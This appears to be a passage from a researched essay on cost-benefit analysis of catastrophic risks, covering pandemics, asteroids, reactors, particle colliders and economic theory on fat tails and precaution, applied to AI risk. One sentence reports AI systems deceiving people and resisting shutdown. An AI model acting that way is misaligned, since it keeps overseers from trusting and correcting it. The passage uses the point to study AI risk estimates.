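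They also explain why such a program might not happen without public money. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that manufacturers have too little incentive to work fast or expand. Governments face a weaker version of the same problem. The United States has a reason to invest because it would gain $61 billion by acting alone, but some of the benefit would go to countries that hadn't paid, which tempts each country to wait for the others. By 2023, companies were already closing some of the factories built for Covid-19.

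### Did well-prepared countries do better against Covid-19?

The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their preparedness for epidemics, came out in October 2019, a few months before Covid-19 spread worldwide and provided a test of the scores.

The first comparisons of preparedness scores with Covid-19 deaths were discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found weak positive correlations, of 0.31 and 0.37, between the two scores and deaths per million up to July 2020, so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths.

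Later researchers found several reasons to distrust that comparison. Rich countries score well, but they also have older populations and record deaths more completely. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute these countries' apparently worse results largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and an earlier start to the epidemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and the UK, the correlation between score and death rate fell from 0.52 early in the pandemic to about zero by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates.

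*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows the effect of each adjustment, with income held constant. The figures are the changes in death rates associated with each 10% step in the index, 300 days after a country's first case.

| Measure of deaths | Change in death rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +3% | −7% to +14% |
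| Corrected for missing reports | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Also corrected for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

After both corrections, greater preparedness is associated with fewer deaths, though the uncertainty range just includes no effect. The link was stronger at 100 days, when the same increase in preparedness was associated with 16% fewer deaths. This may be because preparation helps most before other countries catch up.

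These results make it unlikely that preparedness did harm, but how much it helped is still uncertain. Researchers made the corrections after the puzzling result appeared, and other reasonable corrections might give a different answer. The studies also cover only one pandemic, and countries that score well differ from others in ways besides income and age. Calculating a return from the 10% fewer deaths would require knowing what it costs to raise a country's score, but the index measures capacities, not spending.

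Researchers still study the index. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work published from 2020 to 2024. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) compared 59 countries over the same period and still described the differences in excess deaths as incompletely explained.

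## Hazards with no record of losses: asteroids, reactors and particle colliders

The pandemic estimates draw on a list of hundreds of past epidemics. For some hazards, analysts had no record of losses, but they still calculated whether it was worthwhile to search for asteroids, to make nuclear reactors safer before one had melted down, and to run a physics experiment that a few people feared would destroy the Earth. Each time they had to estimate the probability another way, and some of their methods were much better than others.

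### Counting asteroids instead of deaths

In 2002, NASA asked a team of astronomers and engineers whether to extend its search for dangerous asteroids to those less than 1 kilometer wide. Historians know of no asteroid that killed large numbers of people, so the team estimated the risk from astronomy and physics. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) sets out the steps.

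The first step was to estimate how many asteroids there are, which astronomers can do in several ways. Erosion has erased most of Earth's craters, but the Moon's remain, so lunar craters show how often objects of each size have arrived. Astronomers also count asteroids in telescope surveys and correct for those the telescopes miss. A third method uses repeat sightings. If 60 of the 100 asteroids in a survey were already in the catalog, the catalog must hold about 60% of the total. For the smallest objects, astronomers use sensor records of fireballs in the atmosphere. The crater method gave clearly lower numbers for small asteroids than the other methods, but the team's curve was within about a factor of two of the various estimates.

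The team calculated from the orbits that each potentially hazardous asteroid, meaning one that can come within 7.5 million kilometers of Earth's orbit, has about 8 chances in a billion of hitting Earth in a given year. About 200 of them are wider than 1 kilometer, so one of that size should hit roughly every 600,000 years. Objects of 50 to 100 meters should hit about once in 1,000 years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) shows that an asteroid wider than 140 meters is more likely to hit Earth than a given person is to be struck by lightning. This compares a hit anywhere on Earth with a lightning strike on one person, so it doesn't mean that asteroids are the greater danger to that person.

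The team estimated the damage using models of blasts, ocean waves and climate. Rocky asteroids less than about 150 meters wide release most of their energy in the air, as one did over Siberia in 1908, while those wider than about a kilometer could disrupt the global climate. Combining damage and frequency, the team expected an average of about 300 casualties a year from the asteroids that would still be undiscovered in 2008, though almost every year would have none. It attributed 53% of the casualties to tsunamis, 30% to global climate effects and 17% to blasts on land. The tsunami casualties partly stand in for property damage.

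The team valued each life at $1.6 million by scaling an American figure of about $7 million down to average world income. On that basis, every search system it considered was worth its cost. Over ten years, the lowest return was 11 to 1, for a space telescope combined with a large one on the ground, and the highest was 181 to 1, for continuing an existing survey.

These are averages, and the return on extra spending is much lower. A one-meter telescope in Hawaii would cost $35 million and return 119 to 1. A one-meter telescope in orbit would cost $223 million and return 21 to 1. The extra $188 million would yield about $480 million in added benefits over ten years, or $2.60 per dollar. Over 100 years it would yield about $60 per dollar, because a catalog of asteroids stays useful after the search ends. But the team's spreadsheet discounted future benefits only for inflation, so a life saved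 in 2100 counts as much as one saved in 2010. At the discount rates used for flood walls, the long-run return would be far smaller.

The benefit also depends on what people do with the catalog. NASA counted all the expected damage from a cataloged object as avoided, assuming that decades of warning would leave time to deflect it. The calculation leaves out the cost of a deflection mission, though nobody would have to pay it unless the search found an asteroid on course to hit. The assumption was untested in 2003. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, so engineers now have one direct observation of deflection working.

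### How well the asteroid estimate held up

Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, repeated the exercise for NASA with better models. They expected about 180 casualties a year from the asteroids still undiscovered in 2023, and valued the total harm, including property damage, at $757 million a year. The total was similar to the earlier one, but tsunamis had fallen from 53% of the danger to about 1%, and global climate effects had risen from 30% to 95%. The physics behind the 2003 tsunami estimate had turned out to be largely wrong, and the total stayed similar because other parts of the estimate went up.

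The cost of a search had also risen, to between $750 million and $2 billion. The search would bring expected casualties below 80 a year, saving roughly $420 million a year at the team's values, so it would still pay for itself within about five years of completion.

Estimates of the danger fall as astronomers search, because each asteroid they find and rule out no longer counts as a risk. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection*, a 2013 review by a grantmaking foundation, listed expected deaths of about 150 a year for 2008, 91 in a 2010 report and 64 in a 2012 presentation, with 33 projected for 2030. These figures are not all on the same basis as NASA's, but they illustrate an advantage of this hazard, which is that searching for dangerous asteroids also measures the risk.

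Favorable benefit-cost ratios did not lead to prompt funding. According to *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* (2025), the search for smaller asteroids missed its 2020 deadline and was still incomplete in 2025.

In the latest analysis, *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, Palley, Jose and colleagues built a decision tree with more than 200 branches to calculate how high the value of a life must be for a telescope to be worth its cost. Darden School of Business' *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection*, an article from the university of one of the researchers, reports that the Rubin Observatory in Chile, at about $700 million, is worthwhile if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding an $800 million space telescope is worthwhile above $3 million. The values American agencies use are well above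 both thresholds. NASA's worldwide figure of $1.6 million exceeds only the first, though adjusting it for inflation since 2003 would bring it close to the second.

Palley and colleagues also find that asteroids of 140 meters or less pose a greater combined threat than those of 500 meters or more, since astronomers have already found almost all the large ones. This seems to conflict with the 2017 finding that global effects make up 95% of the remaining danger. Specialists evidently agree that a search is worthwhile but disagree about which asteroids justify it.

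Boslough (2019) objects to putting a price on the losses, because people place very different values on lives, ecosystems and historic cities. He examines the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that spending $1 billion a year to reduce asteroid risk would be worthwhile. The figure is based on an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, a value of several million dollars per life, and the loss of a decade of world output. Changing the value per life changes the amount worth spending almost in proportion.

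### Matheny and the value of future generations

Most of the asteroid danger discussed so far comes from impacts that humanity would survive. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, considered only impacts large enough to kill everyone. He put the chance of such an impact at one in a million per century and assumed that a $20 billion system to find and deflect these asteroids would halve it. He also assumed that without an impact, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for another 1.6 million years, a total of 16 quadrillion years of life. Halving the risk would therefore save an average of 8 billion years of life, at a cost of $2.50 per year.

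Nearly all of this value belongs to people who don't yet exist. If only 10 billion living people counted, with 40 years left each, the same system would save an average of 200,000 years of life at $100,000 per year. Counting future generations makes the cost per year of life 40,000 times lower. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* builds on Matheny's work and gives results with and without the risk of extinction.

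The probability is the best-supported part of the calculation, because astronomers can count large asteroids. The assumption that the system would halve the risk is weaker. NASA noted that comets on very long orbits may cause most impacts of extinction size. Astronomers would probably discover such a comet only months before it arrived, leaving little time to deflect it.

### Reactors: adding up the failure of parts

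In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how often a large American power reactor would melt down. None had yet done so, but the team had records of how often pumps, valves, switches and generators fail.

To build a fault tree, engineers start with the event they fear, such as the loss of all cooling water, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of two failures if either is enough to cause the event, and multiply them if both must happen. An event tree starts with a first fault, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards through each safety system that might stop it.

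Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years and has two backup pumps, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000, and the plant loses all cooling once in 100,000 years. But suppose that 1 time in 1,000 a single cause, such as a flood in the room they share, disables both pumps. The plant then loses all cooling about once in 9,000 years, even though each pump is almost as reliable as before. Most of the danger now comes from the shared cause, which isn't in the records of either pump.

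The study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 years of operation for the two reactors it examined. Its summary put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate one meltdown would be expected. Three accidents have involved major core melting, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. The actual frequency has therefore been about three to five times the estimate, depending on whether one counts the three accidents or the five reactors. Chance could explain part of the difference, since three or more accidents would occur about 8% of the time if the estimate were right. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that the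 team had not studied. The US record of one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with the estimate.

An error by a factor of three to five is modest for a prediction about an accident nobody had seen. The more serious fault was that the study presented its result too confidently. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, and concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water.

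Rasmussen's team had correctly warned that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The team dealt less well with causes that disable several protections together. It accounted more fully for operators failing to act than for operators doing the wrong thing, and it judged that earthquakes and floods would add little to the risk. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the power lines, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once.

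The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses such probabilities to decide which safety improvements are worth their cost. It measures the harm of an accident in person-rem, the radiation dose summed over everyone exposed, and now values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, up from $2,000 in guidance from 1995. The new value comes from multiplying a value of a statistical life of $9 million by a cancer risk of about 5.8 in 10,000 per rem. The NRC applies it to improvements that go beyond adequate protection, since it can require adequate protection at any cost.

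As an invented example, suppose an upgrade lowers the chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 a year, and the accident would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem. The upgrade avoids an average of 50 person-rem a year, worth $260,000. Over 30 years that comes to $5.1 million at a 3% discount rate and $3.2 million at 7%, so a $4 million upgrade would pass only at the 3% rate. The NRC would also count avoided evacuation costs and property damage. If accidents are four times as frequent as estimated from the fault trees, and the upgrade prevents the same share of them, the upgrade is worth $13 million to $20 million and passes easily at either rate.

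### Posner's sum for a particle collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet," a hypothetical speck of strange matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists the conditions for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable and able to carry a negative charge, the collider would have to produce it, and the speck would have to survive being slowed down and then grow without limit. This resembles a fault tree in which the disaster happens only if every branch fails, except that no one has a failure record for any branch.

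Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, nevertheless calculated whether the collider was worth running. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law review article on lawsuits against a later collider in Europe, reports his inputs. Posner assumed scientific benefits of $250 million a year, a number he admitted to having picked "out of the air." Over ten years, that came to $2.1 billion after discounting. Building and running the machine cost $1.7 billion. He put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over ten years. He valued each of 6 billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future generations, which gave a loss of $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting.

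Net benefit = $2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

On these numbers, the collider was not worth running. But the conclusion reverses if the chance of catastrophe is only 20% lower than Posner assumed, and other inputs can change the result much more. The table shows the effect of changing one or two inputs.

| Inputs | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
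| Posner's | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Probability 100 times lower | $5 million | +$395 million |
| Johnson's: benefits of $350 million a year, $35,000 per life | $180 million | +$1.1 billion |
| $5 million per life, living people only | $30 billion | −$30 billion |
| $129,000 per year of life, for 5 billion years | $4 quintillion | −$4 quintillion |

(Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations in the third row. With it, the gain is about $950 million.)

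The last two rows apply Posner's formula to loss figures that Johnson calculates. Posner had lowered the value of a life from about $5 million to $50,000 because he thought people would demand almost no compensation for accepting a sufficiently tiny risk. Johnson replies that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was, so ignoring tiny risks is irrational and a cost-benefit analysis shouldn't do it. He adds that if the loss of the Earth is infinite, the expected loss is zero when the probability is exactly zero but infinite when it is one in a trillion. The physicists' assurance that the danger was insignificant could fairly be read as either probability. He also points out that American courts award no damages for death itself, so the loss could even be set at zero. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little help in this case.

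That conclusion applies more to Posner's calculation than to the method. His net result was small compared with its inputs, so any plausible change to them could reverse it. The benefits of asteroid searches exceeded their costs by so much that similar changes mostly did not reverse the result.

### Limits that are not estimates

Physicists did have evidence about the risk from strangelets. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to those in RHIC, without destroying it. From this, one group inferred that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year run was below 1 in 100,000 under its most cautious assumptions and below 2 in 100 billion under its least cautious. Another group used the rate at which stars explode, since strangelets should destroy stars too, and put its main upper limit on that chance at 2 in 100 million.

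Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. If current theory is right, the probability is exactly zero. In Posner's calculation, the collider breaks even if the chance of disaster is about 1 in 1.25 million. The second group's limit is below that point, so the experiment passes the cost-benefit test if the group's assumptions hold. The most cautious limit from the Moon is above it, but the experiment could still pass because the true chance could be far smaller.

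How reassuring an upper limit on probability is also depends on the size of the disaster. The second group called its limit "safe and stringent." Kent multiplied it by 6 billion people and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit based on the Moon's survival corresponds to up to 60,000 expected deaths. The first group originally described even weaker limits as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but removed those remarks after Kent's criticism.

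Kent proposed a stricter standard, based on British rules for nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of killing about five people must not exceed one in a million. Scaling this up to the world's population gives a maximum acceptable risk of ending the world of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Counting future generations lowers it to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. He rejected the "asteroid test," under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

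He admits that his standard leaves out benefits. A new discovery might save many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. But he replies that this is an argument for taking the risk, whereas the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible.

Kent also discusses a reported claim by the physicist Arthur Compton that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The surviving analysis contains no such probability. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

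### What made an estimate usable

None of these hazards had a record of losses, but risk estimates were better for asteroids and reactors than for colliders because researchers could observe or test more of what causes the harm. Asteroids leave craters and reflect light, and astronomers can calculate their orbits. Meltdowns leave no such traces in advance, but engineers know how a reactor loses its cooling and can test most of the parts involved. For strangelets, physicists had the Moon's survival as evidence, but they could interpret it only by assuming how a particle that nobody has seen would behave.

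The possible errors in these estimates differ accordingly. The estimate of total asteroid danger changed by less than half between 2003 and 2017, although the tsunami part fell almost to zero. The 1975 estimate for reactors was off by a factor of perhaps three to five. Calculations based on the Moon's survival give limits on the collider risk that differ by a factor of 500,000.

An error in the estimated probability matters more when the estimate is close to the break-even point. An asteroid search with a benefit-cost ratio of ten would still break even if the true probability were a tenth of the estimate, but a small overestimate could mean that a marginal reactor upgrade is not worth its cost. For the collider, the limits on the probability of disaster fell on both sides of the break-even point, so the calculation could not show whether the benefits exceeded the costs until the physics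 was settled.

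## Economic theory on extreme and poorly understood risks

The physicists' limits on the collider's danger hold only if their reasoning is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how far to trust a very small probability, given that experts make mistakes. Economists have found separate problems with the loss term in benefit-cost ratios and with calculating ratios for one catastrophe at a time.

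### The chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number holds only if the report's argument is sound, so Ord and colleagues add the cases in which it is not:

Chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in 1 million. The total risk is then a thousand times the report's estimate. That increase alone could have made the collider fail Posner's test, which broke even at a risk of about 1 in 1.25 million.

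A 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. One safety argument for the RHIC particle collider, with a stated limit on the danger of 2 in a billion a year, had about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

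The collider's safety case had a gap because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Even if they did destroy planets, anyone left to consider the question would live on a planet that had survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected this after the machine had run for five years. They put the risk below one in a trillion a year, a tighter limit than the original, so the safety case's conclusion held despite the flaw.

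The weak point in the calculation is the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total is only 2 in a billion. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous.

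The size of the correction should therefore depend on whether the disaster has a plausible mechanism. Researchers have already observed AI systems that deceive people and resist shutdown, so a calculation that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion would need a large correction. There is less reason to raise an estimate that is already high. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about a calculation raises a very low probability but lowers a very high one. If an argument implies a 10% chance of AI catastrophe and is as likely to be wrong as right, the overall probability could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, depending on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is wrong.

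A higher probability also doesn't raise the benefit-cost ratio in proportion, because a safety measure's effectiveness falls as the probability rises. If most of the danger lies in cases the model left out, a measure that engineers designed with the same model may do nothing about them.

Ever smaller probability estimates don't solve the problem. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist referred to a chance below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, RHIC's more powerful successor in Europe, but no chain of human reasoning is that reliable. Independent arguments help more. The same physicist's published analysis has three, each of which applies if the previous one fails. The third is that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still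 see.

### Losses with no upper limit

For some hazards, the expected loss depends almost entirely on the largest events. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that losses exceed $1 billion. The table shows how much each range of losses adds to the expected annual loss, depending on how much the probability of exceeding a loss falls each time that loss grows tenfold.

| Size of loss | Probability falls 100-fold | Probability falls 10-fold | Probability falls about 3-fold |
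|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $18 million | $23 million | $22 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $1.8 million | $23 million | $68 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $0.18 million | $23 million | $216 million |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $0.018 million | $23 million | $684 million |
| All losses above $1 billion | $20 million | No limit | No limit |

In the last two columns, the probability of extreme losses falls so slowly (the tail is so "fat") that the expected loss is infinite unless something caps it. Epidemics are between those two columns on the curve that Glennerster and colleagues used, which is why their estimate of the expected loss doubled when they moved the cut-off to human extinction.

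Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that a hazard can have a fat tail simply because people know little about it. If possible losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the chance of a loss above 5 units is about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is 3 units instead, the chance of such a loss rises to about 1 in 200. More data would reduce this uncertainty but never remove it, because extreme events are rare in the data.

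Weitzman combined this with the idea that a dollar matters more to poorer people. On a common assumption, halving people's consumption makes each remaining dollar four times as valuable, and cutting it by 99% makes each one 10,000 times as valuable. With any finite amount of data, as losses deepen, the value of a dollar rises faster than their probability falls. There is then no upper limit on what society should give up today to secure one more dollar in the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. A measure that protected the future against such losses would have an infinite benefit, so its benefit-cost ratio would be meaningless.

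Weitzman did not recommend spending everything on prevention. To get a finite answer, he assumed a lowest possible level of consumption, which he linked to the value that society places on its own survival. If that value is 1,000 times consumption per person, a 0.5% chance that civilization ends justifies giving up about 83% of consumption to remove the risk. If it is 100 times, the figure is 33%. He considers 100 roughly right for an individual life and probably too low for a civilization, but he has no way to measure the right number, so the estimated benefit depends on a guess.

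Climate change was his main case, and he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes. He didn't discuss computers further. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know how often they strike, and less about bioengineered crops because nature has already tried countless genetic combinations. His test was how much theory and data limit the worst case, and by that test AI seems closer to climate change than to asteroids. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes the lack of data on AI risk and the speculation that capability and danger may jump above certain thresholds. If they do, minor incidents will be a poor guide to the worst ones.

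### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted Weitzman's mathematics but disputed how widely it applies. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that Weitzman's assumptions imply that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. He concluded that losing all consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also argued that physical evidence can set an upper limit on the danger, citing ancient ice cores as evidence that doubling carbon dioxide would not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. That limit is enough to make the expected loss finite.

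Weitzman had already written that caps remove the infinity but leave very large numbers that depend on where the analyst puts the cap. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

Nordhaus's second reply was that a fat tail isn't enough for the theorem to hold. In his simplified version, people's aversion to risk must also be strong compared with how fast the tail thins out. He measured the tail from the worst ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated that the theorem would need a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 4, which he considered higher than normal. (With a coefficient of 2, halving consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable.) However, Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that economists commonly use values from 2 to 5 or even higher, so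 a coefficient of 4 is within the usual range. Nordhaus's data also come from countries that could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be true in a global collapse.

His best point is that the benefit of a measure is the difference it makes to the danger, while Weitzman's theorem describes the size of the danger. If no available measure could stop the very worst asteroids, the expected loss from them would be infinite with or without the spending, so they should not affect the decision. For AI, the benefit of a safety measure depends on whether it would still work against the most capable and hostile systems, which account for most of the expected loss.

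An infinite benefit-cost ratio isn't realistic for preventing AI catastrophes. If only living people count, the loss can't exceed the deaths of everyone alive. Counting future generations raises that limit enormously, as it did in Matheny's asteroid calculation.

Very large gains cause a similar problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth from AI. With realistic risk aversion, the prospect of enormous wealth does not make up for the risk. It can do so only if well-being keeps rising without limit as people get richer. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

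### Several catastrophes at once

Governments that weigh costs against benefits usually approve every project with a benefit-cost ratio above 1. Martin and Pindyck show that this rule can fail when the projects are large relative to the economy. In their example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date unless society averts them. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Consumption starts at 100, and welfare is −(100 ÷ consumption now + 100 ÷ consumption later), so a number closer to zero is better.

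| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 42.25 | 42.25 | −4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe is worth up to 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so either project passes a benefit-cost test if the government considers it first. But once people have paid for one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs, so the best choice is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

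The benefits of averting different catastrophes also interact. If there were only one potential catastrophe, society would pay up to 33% of consumption to avert it. The threat of a second raises this to 40%, because it makes the expected future poorer, and a dollar is worth more to a poorer society. The danger of pandemics and nuclear war could therefore make averting an AI catastrophe more valuable.

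Many small projects can have the same effect as two large ones. Suppose society faces many independent threats, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Martin and Pindyck calculate that society should avert only 17 of them, or 6 if people are much more averse to risk. When threats differ in size, the best set to avert need not include those with the highest benefit-cost ratios. In one of their examples, society should avert the second and third catastrophes but not the first, even though it should choose the first if it could avert only one.

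These results depend on high costs. If each project in the table cost 1% of consumption, averting both would give a welfare of −2.04, better than −3.03 for averting one. Martin and Pindyck accept that the usual rule works for small projects, such as a dam. Spending on AI safety research is tiny compared with the world economy, so its benefit-cost ratio hardly depends on what governments spend on pandemics. The interaction would matter for a policy such as halting AI development for decades, which could cost a large part of future income.

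### Choosing without a credible probability

Most of these arguments still use probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are good enough, because experts' qualitative judgments are often all that analysts have. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at its contractor Morton Thiokol, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper also answers the objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that a big enough threat would justify any demand, however unlikely the threat. It replies that people who warn about AI do not claim that the probability of catastrophe is tiny.

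An analyst without even a rough probability can calculate the break-even risk reduction, as Dobson and colleagues did for pandemics, but the result still depends on the size of the loss. If a $10 billion program breaks even by lowering the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points, it would need to lower the chance of a loss 1,000 times as large by only 0.0001 points. Hardly anyone could judge whether a program had achieved so small a reduction. Existing break-even figures for AI have this weakness.

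Another option is robust decision making. In one version that Mechler describes, the analyst chooses the option with the least regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. In an invented example, experts can't agree whether the expected loss from a hazard is $4 billion or $400 billion. A $10 billion program would halve the loss, and a $100 billion program would cut it by 80%. The table shows the spending plus the remaining loss for each option.

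| Choice | Total cost if the danger is low | Total cost if the danger is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | $4 billion | $400 billion | $220 billion |
| $10 billion program | $12 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion |
| $100 billion program | $101 billion | $180 billion | $97 billion |

The $10 billion program has a benefit-cost ratio of either 0.2 or 20, which is of little use to a government that doesn't know which applies. But the program has the smallest regret. It also has the lowest average cost if the probability of high danger is between 4% and 75%, so experts who disagree widely about that probability could still support it.

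The method still depends on judgment, because someone has to choose the scenarios. If the high estimate were $4,000 billion, the $100 billion program would have the smallest regret. An analyst could make almost any program look best by including a bad enough scenario. Mechler also cautions that robust methods need advanced statistical skills, that few people have applied them outside climate adaptation, and that their results are harder to communicate than a ratio.

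### Precaution and its own risks

A more cautious rule is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table above, it selects the $100 billion program, because $180 billion is the lowest of the three worst cases. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein (2024) considers when regulators should use maximin. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks this happens in real life and may be true of AI. He finds it tempting to eliminate the worst case under such uncertainty, but he warns of serious problems if doing so would impose high risks and costs of its own or rule out large benefits, including possible "miracles."

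The precautionary principle is a related idea in law. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this principle now extends beyond the environment and obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They also want developers to be required to show that their systems are safe before selling them.

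Legal support for this is uneven. Druzin and colleagues cite treaties and European court rulings that apply precaution to public health as well as the environment, but they acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to interpret precaution as reversing that burden. A weaker interpretation, that precaution allows states to restrict AI but does not require them to, has a firmer basis.

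Opponents reply with a cost-benefit argument. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who considers the benefits of AI certain and substantial and sees no consensus that the existential danger is real. He would postpone regulation aimed at that danger until regulators know more. Waiting does little harm if warning signs appear in time to act on them, but great harm if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself. A benefit-cost ratio can't settle this disagreement without an estimate of how much warning there would be.

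Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein, whom critics of precaution often cite, made an exception for catastrophes in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify a large margin of safety when nobody can assign probabilities, and regulators would choose the cheapest way to achieve it. This is cost-effectiveness analysis, which takes the goal as given, whereas cost-benefit analysis also tests whether the goal is worth its cost. Sunstein's 2024 warning about lost benefits makes the exception harder to apply to AI, because forgoing a new medicine or a cheaper source of energy to prevent a catastrophe could lead to many deaths.

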